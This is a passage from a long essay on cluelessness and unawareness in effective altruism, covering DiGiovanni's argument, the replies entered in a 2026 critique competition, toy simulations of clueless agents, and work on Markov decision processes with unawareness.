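If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. Humans might be worse than AIs by the altruist's standards if, for example, they thought less carefully before making their values permanent. But the work can be harmful even when the benevolent future is better than the rogue one. With these probabilities, the work is beneficial only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue future, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one.

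DiGiovanni calls this a failure of outcome robustness, meaning it isn't clear whether the intended result would be good. An intervention also needs implementation robustness, which means that it produces the intended result without side effects that outweigh it. AI control could make companies complacent, making a takeover more likely. In another of his calculations, changing the effect on the rogue future from −0.005 to +0.005, with the probability coming from "other," turns a gain of 0.0005 into a loss of 0.0045. The work could also prevent a takeover but contribute to a race between countries that ends in war. If the work lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.002 and all of this goes to the benevolent future, there is a gain of 0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to "other" instead, there is a loss of about 0.0003.

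He says he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, because nobody has a basis for more precise ones. The calculations show that ranges this wide leave open whether the work does more good than harm, but they can't show that the ranges should be this wide. Greaves and MacAskill thought that no reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. They disagree about how much harm it is reasonable to take seriously.

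### Other ways of setting priorities

Effective altruists had already proposed ways to handle unknown considerations. The simplest is to assume that they affect all strategies equally and therefore cancel out. In the advocacy example, this means using p₂ alone, which favors advocating by 4. DiGiovanni argues that new discoveries undermine this assumption. Once you realize that advocacy could help misaligned AIs, you have some reason to be more pessimistic about the remaining unknowns and perhaps some reason to be less so, and nothing suggests that these reasons are exactly equal. Assuming that the considerations you know of are representative has the same flaw, because it treats your biases as canceling out when you merely don't know their direction.

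Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggested learning from the past. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen today's world, but would have done well to promote peace and philosophical reflection, so perhaps we should too. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. Human welfare over the last two centuries depended mostly on economics, politics and biology, whereas the welfare of all beings may come to depend on things like the behavior of superintelligent AIs in space. The past also looks worse if you count farmed animals, since peace and prosperity helped factory farming spread. Evidence this weak does not settle the comparison, just as a small bonus does not.

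Others prefer strategies that rest on simple arguments, because a long chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong. DiGiovanni agrees that each complicated effect is less likely than a simple one. But there may be so many complicated effects that their total is still large. To ignore them, you would need a reason to think they are very unlikely as a group or that they average out.

He considers the focus on lock-in one of the strongest approaches in theory. It recommends preventing events that would permanently settle the long-term future, such as a permanent loss of human control to AI. AI control is one such strategy, and he thinks the others have the same problems. Even in a favorable case, it can be unclear whether an intervention does more good than harm. Suppose an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one, and 1 point from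 the rogue future to the malevolent one. You are sure that benevolent is better than rogue, and rogue better than malevolent, but you don't know by how much. If the first gap is 1 and the second is 5, the intervention is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. If the second gap is 20, it is worth −0.1.

The most modest strategy is to save money, do research and leave the decisions to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni accepts that this might help them find something worth doing. But research can spread dangerous ideas or draw attention to the wrong plans, and people who save may miss an opportunity that won't come again. He admits that these drawbacks sound far-fetched, but so do the ways in which today's savings might improve the far future.

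This creates some tension with DiGiovanni's own advice. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he quotes a writer who imagines sitting at a poker table without knowing what a card game is. A sensible person there would ask about the rules before calculating any odds. He likewise thinks people should reflect on what good decisions are, and he ends the sequence with a call for reflection. But by the test he proposes, the impartial good gives no reason to reflect rather than do nothing. He suggests that some other principle might provide one.

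DiGiovanni also doesn't think you can ignore the problem and bet on whatever would look best without it. If unawareness made every action's expected value zero, the bet would make sense, because only the cases in which you aren't clueless would affect your choice. But an action whose value could be strongly positive or strongly negative still affects the calculation. Avoiding risk or ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help either, since you can't apply these rules without knowing what the outcomes are worth. He recommends falling back on values that don't depend on the impartial good, such as integrity and care for the people you love.

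### What comes from the theory of unawareness

DiGiovanni takes the central idea and the catch-all from the literature on unawareness. His references include Steele and Stefánsson, de Canson and Roussos, and Grant and Quiggin. Much like Grant and Quiggin, who wrote about learning from past surprises, he infers from earlier discoveries that there are probably more to come. He also agrees with de Canson that evidence can bear on a catch-all whose content nobody knows, though he thinks the evidence points in several directions at once.

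None of the steps uses reverse Bayesianism. He comes closest to a theory of awareness growth when he asks whether discovering a new hypothesis should change what you expect from the possibilities you *still* haven't thought of. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't cover that question. Pettigrew's finding that few norms constrain new credences after awareness grows would have suited his argument better, but he doesn't cite it.

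In DiGiovanni's formal model, you list some token worlds, give them values and assign them imprecise credences. Heifetz and his co-authors represent unawareness with several state spaces, which this model doesn't use. You are aware of every token world, since you chose it. The only sign of unawareness is that you don't trust your list to represent what it stands for.

The cluelessness therefore comes mainly from the imprecise credences. If you gave the token worlds precise probabilities, you could compare any two strategies, however much you had failed to conceive of. Conversely, an agent who had conceived of every possibility could still be clueless if its credences were imprecise enough, as Mogensen's donor is. DiGiovanni notes that even precise credences in the hypotheses would not make the strategies comparable if the credences in the token worlds within them remained imprecise. He thinks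 the credences in token worlds should be imprecise because of unawareness.

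## 2025 to 2026: Replies to the unawareness argument

DiGiovanni advised altruists to fall back on values such as integrity when the impartial good can't guide them. This is harder if you still take the impartial good seriously. Suppose you could kick a puppy. An onlooker who works in AI safety might be so appalled that she works harder, which might make human extinction slightly more or less likely. If you are clueless about such effects, the impartial good gives you no reason to leave the puppy alone. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025) proposed a rule that forbids the kick without rejecting the argument for cluelessness.

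### Setting a clueless view aside

The rule applies to what he calls normative views, each of which combines a moral theory, standards for forming beliefs and a method of deciding. In his example, you give a weight of 0.9 to impartial consequentialism with imprecise beliefs, which leaves you clueless. You give 0.05 to a view based on "bracketing," a method that Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed in 2025, in which you leave out the individuals you are clueless about. Here, only the puppy remains. You give the last 0.05 to following your conscience.

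A popular way to combine such views is to average their scores, weighted by your confidence in each. Some made-up numbers show why this fails. Suppose leaving the puppy alone is better by 1 for the puppy, while the remote effects could add anything from −100 to 100. On the clueless view, the advantage of not kicking is then between −99 and 101. If it is 1 on the other two views, and you have 90% confidence in the clueless view and 10% in the other two combined, the average runs from 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89 to 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 1 = 91. You still can't say which action is better, even though no view favors the kick.

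Under metanormative bracketing, you look for the largest group of views that together favor one action. Bracketing and conscience together favor not kicking the puppy. If you added the clueless view, the group would no longer favor either action, so you leave that view out and don't kick. The two remaining views have a combined weight of only 0.1, but this doesn't matter because the excluded view has no preference.

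With three or more options, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. DiGiovanni's rule therefore starts by excluding any action that is "covered," meaning that some other action beats it and also beats everything it beats. If the views share a common scale and each pair of actions has a single largest group, the rule then selects the remaining action with the highest total margin over the others. Otherwise, the rule permits all the remaining actions.

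What the rule permits can depend on how finely you divide views. In a case by Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer, Elena, has found a dangerous flaw in a product and can leak it to the press or report it internally. If she divides her confidence between a mildly partial consequentialism and virtue ethics, the rule permits both actions. If she splits each of these into two narrower views, it permits only one. DiGiovanni leaves this problem for later work, but argues that no reasonable way of dividing views would permit kicking the puppy.

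The rule is less helpful for choosing a career. You might give some weight to a view with precise beliefs that favors work on the far future. That view isn't clueless, so you can't leave it out, and it assigns astronomical benefits to such work. DiGiovanni answers that you can't put these benefits on the same scale as near-term ones without considering the reasons behind the numbers, and he finds the reasons for precise beliefs weak. He thinks his rule plausibly favors near-term causes, though he doesn't call the opposite conclusion unreasonable. The rule works well in the puppy case because the other views agree, but it doesn't specify how much each view's numbers should count when they disagree, so you have to judge that yourself.

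### Three premises

DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument of his sequence in *Cluelessness* on June 19. He says you "c-prefer" action A to action B if your reason for preferring A is an impartial comparison of the possible consequences. The argument now has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise.

1. You are justified in c-preferring A to B only if you "expect" that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A a higher expected value.
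2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealized self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally.
3. Because of unawareness, our understanding of every pair of actions is that coarse.

**Conclusion:** We aren't justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

You can follow this version without knowing how unawareness-inclusive expected value works. "Expect" is deliberately loose and covers any rough weighing of what the idealized self might conclude. The second premise is that we shouldn't give actions precise expected values and that we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess.

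DiGiovanni thinks that what people should work on depends on which premise they reject. Someone who thinks it is enough to count only the consequences they have some idea about should arguably work on near-term problems. Someone who thinks we should make a best guess about all the consequences should look for projects that remain good after allowing for as many strange considerations as possible. He expected critiques of the first premise and of the claim about best guesses to be the most productive, partly because he was confused about them.

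### The competition

On the same day, *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited critiques on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Entrants to the Cluelessness Critiques Competition had to challenge a premise, challenge the step from the premises to the conclusion, or accept the conclusion and say what an impartial altruist should do. The deadline was August 14. Macroscopic Ventures, which funds research on cluelessness, offered $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000 for the best essays and up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution.

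The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton. The forum user Anon324 thought it strange that the author under criticism and his co-author were among them. The concern is fair, though the judges published comments giving their reasons.

In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced on August 29 that they had received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize, while Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially shared second. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, so they did not award the $50,000 prize, which remains open.

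### Do you need to expect a better outcome?

One could reject the normative premise by saying that good heuristics are enough. Thorstad and Mogensen suggested in 2020 that clueless agents could compare actions using heuristics instead of expected values. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic can justify a c-preference only if you have some reason to think it tracks the consequences.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), which appeared too late for the competition, takes a different approach, based on the work of the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and an extra $20 for either wouldn't settle it. The tickets for the two holidays are in separate bags, one of which also contains $20. You know which bag has the money, but not which ticket is in which bag. You should clearly take the bag with the money, even though you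 know you would have no preference if you could see the tickets. So a preference can be rational even if you don't expect a better-informed version of yourself to share it.

DiGiovanni had already answered Hare's argument in June. He said that such principles don't show which option has better expected consequences, so they can't justify a c-preference. The example also doesn't seem to count against the normative premise. The idealized self in that premise can add up possible consequences but doesn't know which ticket is in which bag. If each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag, this self would take the money too.

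Thornley's essay gives a better counterexample. Suppose you are so clueless about some proposition X that your set of probabilities for it ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can choose an option that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by each option at three probabilities in your set.

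| Option | X has probability 0.005 | X has probability 0.5 | X has probability 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The normative premise rules out c-preferring either gamble to saving one life, because each gamble does worse at one end of the probability range. But saving one life isn't the best option at any probability, and Thornley thinks choosing it would be wrong.

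The last row shows that the conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. Tossing a coin is better than saving one life at every probability, so DiGiovanni's own test justifies c-preferring it. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best on any probability function in your set, some way of randomizing over the other actions is better on all of them.

Thornley thinks that many ordinary actions are like this. You could donate $5 to a charity, or $4.99, or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection alone could convince you that exactly $5 is best. If it couldn't, some random mixture beats giving $5, although you may not know which. Thornley concludes that you should avoid actions that are never best and choose one that is uniquely best on some function. The easiest function to use is the one you would report if someone forced you to give numbers. You would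 then act much like someone with precise beliefs.

A commenter found a gap in the donation example. To show that an action is never best, you have to show that something else is strictly better on every function. Being unable to rank $5 above nearby amounts on reflection shows only that they might be equally good. Another commenter asked whether the test would rule out every amount. Thornley answered that extreme choices would pass, such as giving away all your money, since you can't give any more.

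Clifton called the argument "really neat" but gave three reasons for not being persuaded yet. First, he wouldn't let an action's being best on one function override other moral views, because the same action may be terrible on another function. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. Second, he doubted that we can tell which actions are never best. Third, he disliked being required to prefer a coin toss when, once the coin had landed, he would have no preference for the action it selected.

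DiGiovanni wrote in September that his argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an idealized self, though he didn't mention Thornley. The coin toss still refutes the conclusion as he had worded it, because preferring the toss to saving one life is a c-preference that his test supports. The result is modest, though. It can rule out saving one life instead of tossing the coin, but it permits both of two actions when each is best on some function, such as advocating for digital minds and opposing such advocacy.

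Another objection is that incomparable preferences leave you open to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave you worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument, which he takes from Gustafsson (2022), assumes that a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead, regardless of any plans you have made. He finds that assumption much less plausible than his normative premise.

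### Where understanding becomes too coarse

Ngo, another critic DiGiovanni answers, challenges the empirical premise by arguing that we face the same difficulties in everyday life. We can't model all the consequences of ordinary decisions and are unaware of some, but presumably we aren't clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni replies that our understanding becomes too coarse once the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks promoting the impartial good crosses this threshold, while everyday decisions don't.

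In his short story *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks where the threshold is. You board a train to a country whose people hold c-preferences no better justified than the opposite ones. You want to stay on as long as possible but get off before the border. Nobody announces the border, and all the passengers believe they get off early enough.

Each station is a decision, and the decisions become more realistic along the way. At the first station, you can refuse to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. Almost everyone who thinks extinction is bad stays on the train here. At the second, you can stop a superintelligent AI that hates people from trying to kill everyone. The AI would very probably succeed, but if it failed, the survivors might become better at avoiding later disasters, so stopping it has a small chance of making extinction more likely. Tony, an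 experienced passenger, compares this to preventing small forest fires, which can make later ones worse.

The complications grow as the attacker becomes less likely to succeed. When the decision is whether to stop Donald Trump from launching a first nuclear strike on Russia, some groups of people would probably survive the attack and might rebuild a more careful civilization. Later stations involve lobbying the US government to spend more on nuclear nonproliferation or to take the extinction risk from nuclear weapons more seriously. Such lobbying could distract from AI or make rivals more suspicious. Tony always gets off before the first decision that a real person might face, but she can't say exactly where the border is.

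Buhler uses the story to separate two claims. "Unconditional cluelessness" is the claim that nobody could be justified in c-preferring anything, even in an imaginary case. The button case is a counterexample, and he quotes DiGiovanni as conceding that with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, we might be able to compare some actions. "Expansive cluelessness" is the claim that people alive today have no justified c-preferences in nearly any situation they may face. Buhler doesn't refute this claim, but he asks why the border between justified and unjustified c-preferences should put *every* real decision on the unjustified side.

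A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because Buhler specifies its long-term effects. If the button merely had a label saying that it would cause a catastrophe, you would be clueless again. Buhler answered with the case of the superintelligent AI, where the outcome is uncertain but the uncertainty seems manageable. This shows that we don't need certainty, but the AI case is still far simpler than any real one because Buhler specifies what the AI wants and that it will probably succeed.

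People can disagree about which choices are arbitrary, so DiGiovanni's threshold is less helpful than it first appears. But the threshold's vagueness doesn't prove that any real decision falls short of it, just as the lack of a sharp line between bald and not bald doesn't prove that a particular man has hair. Buhler presents the story as a way to look for counterexamples and doesn't claim to have found one.

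*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* gives the example of starting a nuclear war, which its author thinks we can reasonably expect to be bad on impartial grounds. The author is more confident of that than of DiGiovanni's premises taken together. The post supports this with a principle called Value Correlation, which holds that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. Saving someone's life, for example, is more likely to help the future than to harm it.

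A commenter replied by imagining an opponent who has the same evidence but guesses that a nuclear war would be good, because the survivors might be more peaceful. The commenter asked why we should trust either guess more than a coin toss. The author answered that skeptics can ask the same about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. This is true, but DiGiovanni doesn't demand proof against every skeptic. He doubts intuitions about the impartial good, not everyday judgments.

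The commenter also observed that human activity now causes enormous suffering to farmed animals. If visible value were a reliable guide, this suffering could be a reason to welcome human extinction, which the author presumably doesn't do. Value Correlation therefore seems to be one consideration among many, and an altruist would still need to know how to weigh it against the others.

### Choosing when actions are incomparable

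In his essay, Vinding questions whether we should look for a yes-or-no verdict on whether one action is better than another. Under the maximality rule, a single probability function can rule out a preference for an action, even if that action has the higher expected value under all the others. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges of expected value, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

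In the earlier example, advocating for digital minds was worth between 2 and 14, and not advocating was worth 4. The midpoints are 8 and 4, and the half-widths are 6 and 0, so the degree of preference for advocating is (8 − 4) / (6 + 0), or about 0.67. Under maximality, the two options are incomparable. Vinding recommends choosing whichever option scores best, and suggests doing research to refine our estimates and building up flexible resources.

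Mogensen thought the essay's concerns about maximality, including its sensitivity to outliers and small updates, were worth taking seriously. But he wasn't sure how to understand a graded answer to whether to prefer one action, since that question seems to call for a yes or no. Clifton thought the boundaries of our sets of probabilities are too fuzzy for us to calculate even a degree of preference. He also objected that the measure violates independence, the principle that mixing the same third prospect into two options shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Shared uncertainty also causes trouble for the measure. Suppose both actions had the same unknown side effect, worth anything from −100 to 100. The difference between the actions on each function would stay the same, but the degree of preference would fall to 4 / (106 + 100), or about 0.02.

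"Impartial Partially" accepts that we can't compare total consequences and defends a version of bracketing that was rejected in the original proposal. On this view, you consider each person separately, ignore those for whom you can't tell which action is better, and add up the verdicts for the rest. If an action is better for one person and you are clueless about its effects on everyone else, you should choose it. The essay argues that our altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a verdict about a group shouldn't override those reasons.

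DiGiovanni said the essay had made him more favorable to this version, though he would rather consider moments in people's lives than whole people. He still doubted that it would tell anyone what to do. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how these effects balance. Mogensen raised the further difficulty that the verdict may depend on how we decide who counts as the same person in different outcomes.

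### A simulation of clueless agents

These replies all concern what a clueless person may prefer. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tries to measure what happens to agents that act on different answers to that question. It has three models, of which the first two are computer simulations and the third needs only a short calculation.

In the first model, an agent chooses one of ten interventions or a safe option at each of 500 steps. The safe option is always worth 0. Each intervention has a fixed true value per step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of them are harmful. When the agent tries one, it sees the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The program ran 300 times and compared four agents.

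| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Draws a value for each intervention from its current beliefs and takes the best, or the safe option if that is better | About 661 |
| Free-picker | Holds imprecise beliefs and picks at random from the options that no other option clearly beats | About 670 |
| Random | Picks any intervention at random | Near 0 |
| Defaulter | Holds the same imprecise beliefs as the free-picker but takes the safe option unless an intervention is clearly better | Exactly 0 |

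The two imprecise agents have a set of priors for each intervention, with averages from −1.5 to 1.5. An option is "clearly beaten" if its highest estimate is below another option's lowest. At the start, none of the ten interventions is clearly beaten, and neither is the safe option. With these settings, the range of estimates for an intervention is 12 / (4 + n) wide after n tries, so it shrinks from 3 to 0.5 after 20 tries. The free-picker therefore learns which interventions work. On average, it had fewer than two options left by step 100 and one by the end. The difference between its total and the precise Bayesian's was within the noise.

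The defaulter never acted in any of the 300 runs. Its lowest estimate for every intervention started at −1.5, so it took the safe option, learned nothing, and faced the same choice at the next step. This result can be deduced from the setup without running a simulation. In a harsher version, the interventions' average value was −0.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the priors' averages ranged from −2 to 2. The precise Bayesian and the free-picker still did well, and the defaulter still got 0.

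The essay concludes that an agent loses almost nothing from incomparability, but loses a lot by treating it as a reason to do nothing when the agent could learn by acting. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction and that the impartial good doesn't favor it either. dan.pandori accepted this correction. The defaulter is therefore a warning to readers who take cluelessness as a reason to do nothing, rather than a model of DiGiovanni's position.

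The second model removes the feedback and offers a single choice between two actions, worth u and −u, where u is again drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The precise agent acts on a guess unrelated to u. Over 200,000 trials, it averaged 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002. Tossing a coin also averaged 0.001, and abstaining gave 0. The essay grants that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. This is a substantial concession, because nobody observes the total consequences of an action.

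### Exploring when you don't know how long you have

The third model is about the value of discovering new considerations. An agent can stay in a familiar domain worth 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one governed by a mechanism it doesn't know about. With probability p, the new domain is worth 2 per step. Otherwise, the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar domain. The agent learns which is the case after one visit.

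If the domain is good, the agent gains about 1 for each of its T steps, and if not, it loses about 50. Exploring is therefore better if p is above roughly 50 / (50 + T), which is within 0.01 of the thresholds in the essay.

| Number of steps | Exploring is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

Now suppose the agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring is better throughout this range, so even an agent that uses the maximality rule should explore. With 250 steps, exploring is worse at the bottom of the range, so the agent is clueless again. The essay concludes that an altruist can sometimes compare long-term policies even when the individual acts are incomparable.

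DiGiovanni objected that we don't know how many steps we have. If T could be anything from 100 to 500, the two policies are incomparable. He also pointed out that becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of *all* those that could change whether an action is good. The model leaves out this difficulty because a single visit reveals everything that matters. If exploration takes a very long time to become useful, the harm it does along the way may outweigh the eventual benefit.

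Both objections seem right, and the size of the possible loss also matters. According to the essay, a long enough horizon makes up for any finite loss. But if the loss could be 5,000 instead of 50, the agent would need more than 28,000 steps before exploring was better throughout the same range. dan.pandori replied that the remaining disagreement was empirical and asked what observation would convince DiGiovanni that people can predict the long-term effects of their actions.

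### What simulated agents can show

DiGiovanni has argued that performance can't determine which beliefs to hold, because any measure of performance assumes facts or probabilities that a clueless person lacks. The essay replies that his own normative premise refers to what an idealized self would conclude, which presupposes that some outcomes really are better than others, even if we can't tell which. A programmer can stipulate which outcomes are better, hide this from the agents, and measure how well each agent does by the idealized standard.

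The answer justifies using simulations. They can show what a decision rule leads to in a given environment, and here they separate the effects of imprecise beliefs from those of defaulting to inaction. But the averages also depend on how the programmer generated the environments. To conclude that real altruists should act like the free-picker, you would have to think that their situation resembles the first model, with its constant feedback and its balance of good and bad interventions. The empirical premise is about whether it does, and the essay acknowledges that no toy model can settle that.

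According to an authorship note, Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay, including its argument, simulations and code. dan.pandori chose this critique from several the model proposed, directed the work, read the essay and code, and reproduced the results. The text is otherwise unedited, and dan.pandori endorses the argument but felt conflicted about posting it. The competition allowed AI use, though Tremlett and Aldred warned that AI-written text would very probably make an entry ineligible. The essay did not win or make the judges' shortlist.

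### Little use of the theory of awareness growth

*The Learning Trap* lists Karni and Vierø's 2013 paper and Steele and Stefánsson's book in its references but uses neither in its argument. Its third model is meant to show awareness growing, yet the agent starts with a range of probabilities for whether the new domain is good or bad. The agent has therefore already conceived of both possibilities, and it learns on its first visit which one is true. An unaware agent would have no such probabilities to begin with, and reverse Bayesianism wouldn't supply them.

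Thornley, Buhler and *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* don't use the theory either. Going by the judges' comments, the other two winning essays are about graded preferences and bracketing. Another entry, Afonso's *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* (2026), argues that no decision procedure can have a certain small set of commonsense properties together. Despite its title, it follows DiGiovanni in representing unawareness by sets of probability distributions.

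## Whether the two fields took notice, up to 2026

The people who replied to DiGiovanni used little of the theory of awareness growth, and specialists in that theory seem to have paid even less attention to alignment. The clearest exception is Burkhard Schipper, an economist who helped develop the model with many state spaces. He commented on *Open-minded updatelessness* and lists it in *The Unawareness Bibliography*, which covers more than 200 works.

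The evidence on whether each field noticed the other comes from reference lists, acknowledgments, this bibliography and a few publication records. None of these is a full citation index or covers forum discussions, so economists or philosophers may have cited the alignment works elsewhere.

### Where the three works appeared

| Work | Where it appeared | Peer reviewed? | Work on unawareness that it cites | Entry in Schipper's bibliography |
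|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's model splintering (2020) | Forum posts | No | None in the 2020 text | No |
| *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) | LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Center on Long-Term Risk's website | No | Karni and Vierø; Heifetz, Meier and Schipper; Wenmackers and Romeijn; Mahtani; Steele and Stefánsson | Yes |
| DiGiovanni's unawareness argument (2025) | Online posts | No | Steele and Stefánsson; de Canson; Roussos; Grant and Quiggin | No, but the last update was in February 2025, before the sequence came out |

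Commenters such as Kokotajlo did some of the work of referees, but an economist who looks for new work in journals would not find any of these posts. Most people who discuss the three works, such as Demski and the entrants to the cluelessness competition, are in alignment or effective altruism.

Two of the works also come from overlapping groups of people, which may explain why they draw on some of the same philosophers. In the acknowledgments of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin thank DiGiovanni and Soto as well as Schipper. The three authors later worked with DiGiovanni on bracketing, and Clifton helped judge the competition. Armstrong has less connection to the group, and Macé and colleagues mention ontological crises only in a footnote.

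### What Schipper's lists show

An entry in the bibliography is only weak evidence of influence, since Schipper invites authors to email him if they want their work included, and he already knew this post from commenting on it. A missing entry is also weak evidence of a lack of influence. The bibliography has nothing by Armstrong or de Blanc, but it also omits de Canson, Pettigrew, and Wenmackers and Romeijn, who all work directly on how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

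Schipper's *Research* page lists about 70 papers, some as recent as 2026, and none of their titles mentions AI or alignment. The closest is probably a 2010 experiment on how people play against learning algorithms. His recent papers apply unawareness to auctions, monetary policy and marriage matching. He doesn't appear to have written a paper about alignment, though the titles wouldn't show whether he mentions it in passing.

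He does think the theory matters for humanity's largest decisions. On the website of The Unawareness Project, his initiative to support research on the subject, he says people face unknown unknowns when they choose a career, a spouse or a market to enter, and that humanity faces them when it deals with "existential risks and opportunities." This is close to DiGiovanni's subject, but the site doesn't mention AI.

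Citation counts give a sense of how large these literatures are. *Interactive Unawareness* had 161 citations by April 2025, and the dynamic games paper that Macé and colleagues used had 37, according to EconPapers' *Details about Burkhard Schipper*. A philosophy archive's record of Steele and Stefánsson's book showed 13 citations in late 2025. The three it displayed were de Canson's article, an encyclopedia entry on decision theory and a paper about reasons and value. These databases mostly track academic papers in their own fields, so they probably miss many citations in forum posts.

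### Philosophers of awareness growth

Philosophers who work on awareness growth mostly use examples about people, such as Mahtani's singer in the shower and de Canson's wrapped book. Steele and Stefánsson use the history of computers to show how hard it is to foresee a technology's effects, but that example isn't about how a machine should reason.

Roussos is the closest link between the two groups. He gave the talk on unawareness and longtermism that anticipated DiGiovanni's argument, and later published his theory of awareness revision in a philosophy journal. But his work with Jebari was about existential risk in general, not the design of AI systems. Mogensen, another philosopher, engaged with DiGiovanni's argument as a competition judge, but came to it through his work on cluelessness.

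Some computer scientists have a better claim to joining the two subjects. They added unawareness to the standard model of a learning agent and proved when such an agent can succeed. They were interested in robots and systems that learn from human experts, not in alignment.

### Agents that don't know all their actions

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which gives it a reward and moves it to a new state with a certain probability. Good algorithms already existed for agents that don't know the rewards or probabilities, but they assumed the agent knows every action it could take.

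Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, dropped this assumption because it fails in cases such as programming a humanoid robot. (Schipper's bibliography dates the paper to 2010.) The robot may have more than 20 joints that move independently. Its designers can program a few actions, such as walking on a level floor, but can't list every useful sequence of movements for crossing uneven rocks.

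The agent in their model has a special "explore" action, which may reveal an action it didn't know about. If there are j actions left to discover in a state, and the agent has already explored there t − 1 times without success, its next attempt succeeds with probability D(j, t).

How D changes over time depends on the problem. If you are looking for the power button on a new phone, each place you rule out makes the next more likely to be right. If you are looking for a mathematical proof, each failure makes you more inclined to think there isn't one. If you test possible actions at random, the probability stays the same.

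The main result depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If this sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act almost optimally, with a probability as close to 1 as you like. If the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and there is something worth discovering, then no algorithm can guarantee this. That is because the probability of failing forever is the product of the probabilities of failing on each attempt, which stays above zero when the sum is finite.

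Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state, where the agent knows one action and knows that exactly one better action exists. It even knows the better action's reward. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the probability that it still hasn't found the action after t attempts is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than 1/2. The table compares this with two cases in which the sum is infinite.

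| Attempts | Probability of no discovery if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² | If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) | If D(1, t) = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

An agent can know that it is missing something, and exactly how much that thing is worth, and still have no reliable way to find it. For example, a mathematician may know that a proof settling a famous unsolved problem would be valuable without knowing what the proof is.

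Their algorithm, URMAX, extends the earlier RMAX, which treats every untested action as if it gave the highest possible reward, so that the agent has a reason to test it. URMAX treats exploring the same way until the agent has explored K₀ times in a state, then rules it out there. K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which the sum of the D values reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 10 states and a δ of 0.05, K₀ is 669 if D is always 1/100, and 1,220 if D is 1/(t + 1).

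The algorithm works without being given the number of states or actions. It starts with low estimates of both and raises them. The time it needs depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually consider manageable. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

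But the agent needs to know D, the probability of making a discovery. Reverse Bayesianism leaves open how much credence a new possibility should get, and this model avoids a similar problem by giving the agent D. That is reasonable for a robot that tests a finite set of movements at random, but much less so for an altruist wondering whether they have missed a crucial consideration about the far future, since they have no comparable way to estimate D. The altruist also never observes the total consequences of an action, whereas the robot observes its rewards.

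Halpern also worked with Rêgo on games with unaware players, and Halpern and colleagues cite that work alongside a paper by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Rong continued the research in her 2016 doctoral thesis at Cornell, where she applied the model to a robot-motion problem with about 1,000 states. The three published a conference paper on robotics that year.

### Learning new concepts from an expert

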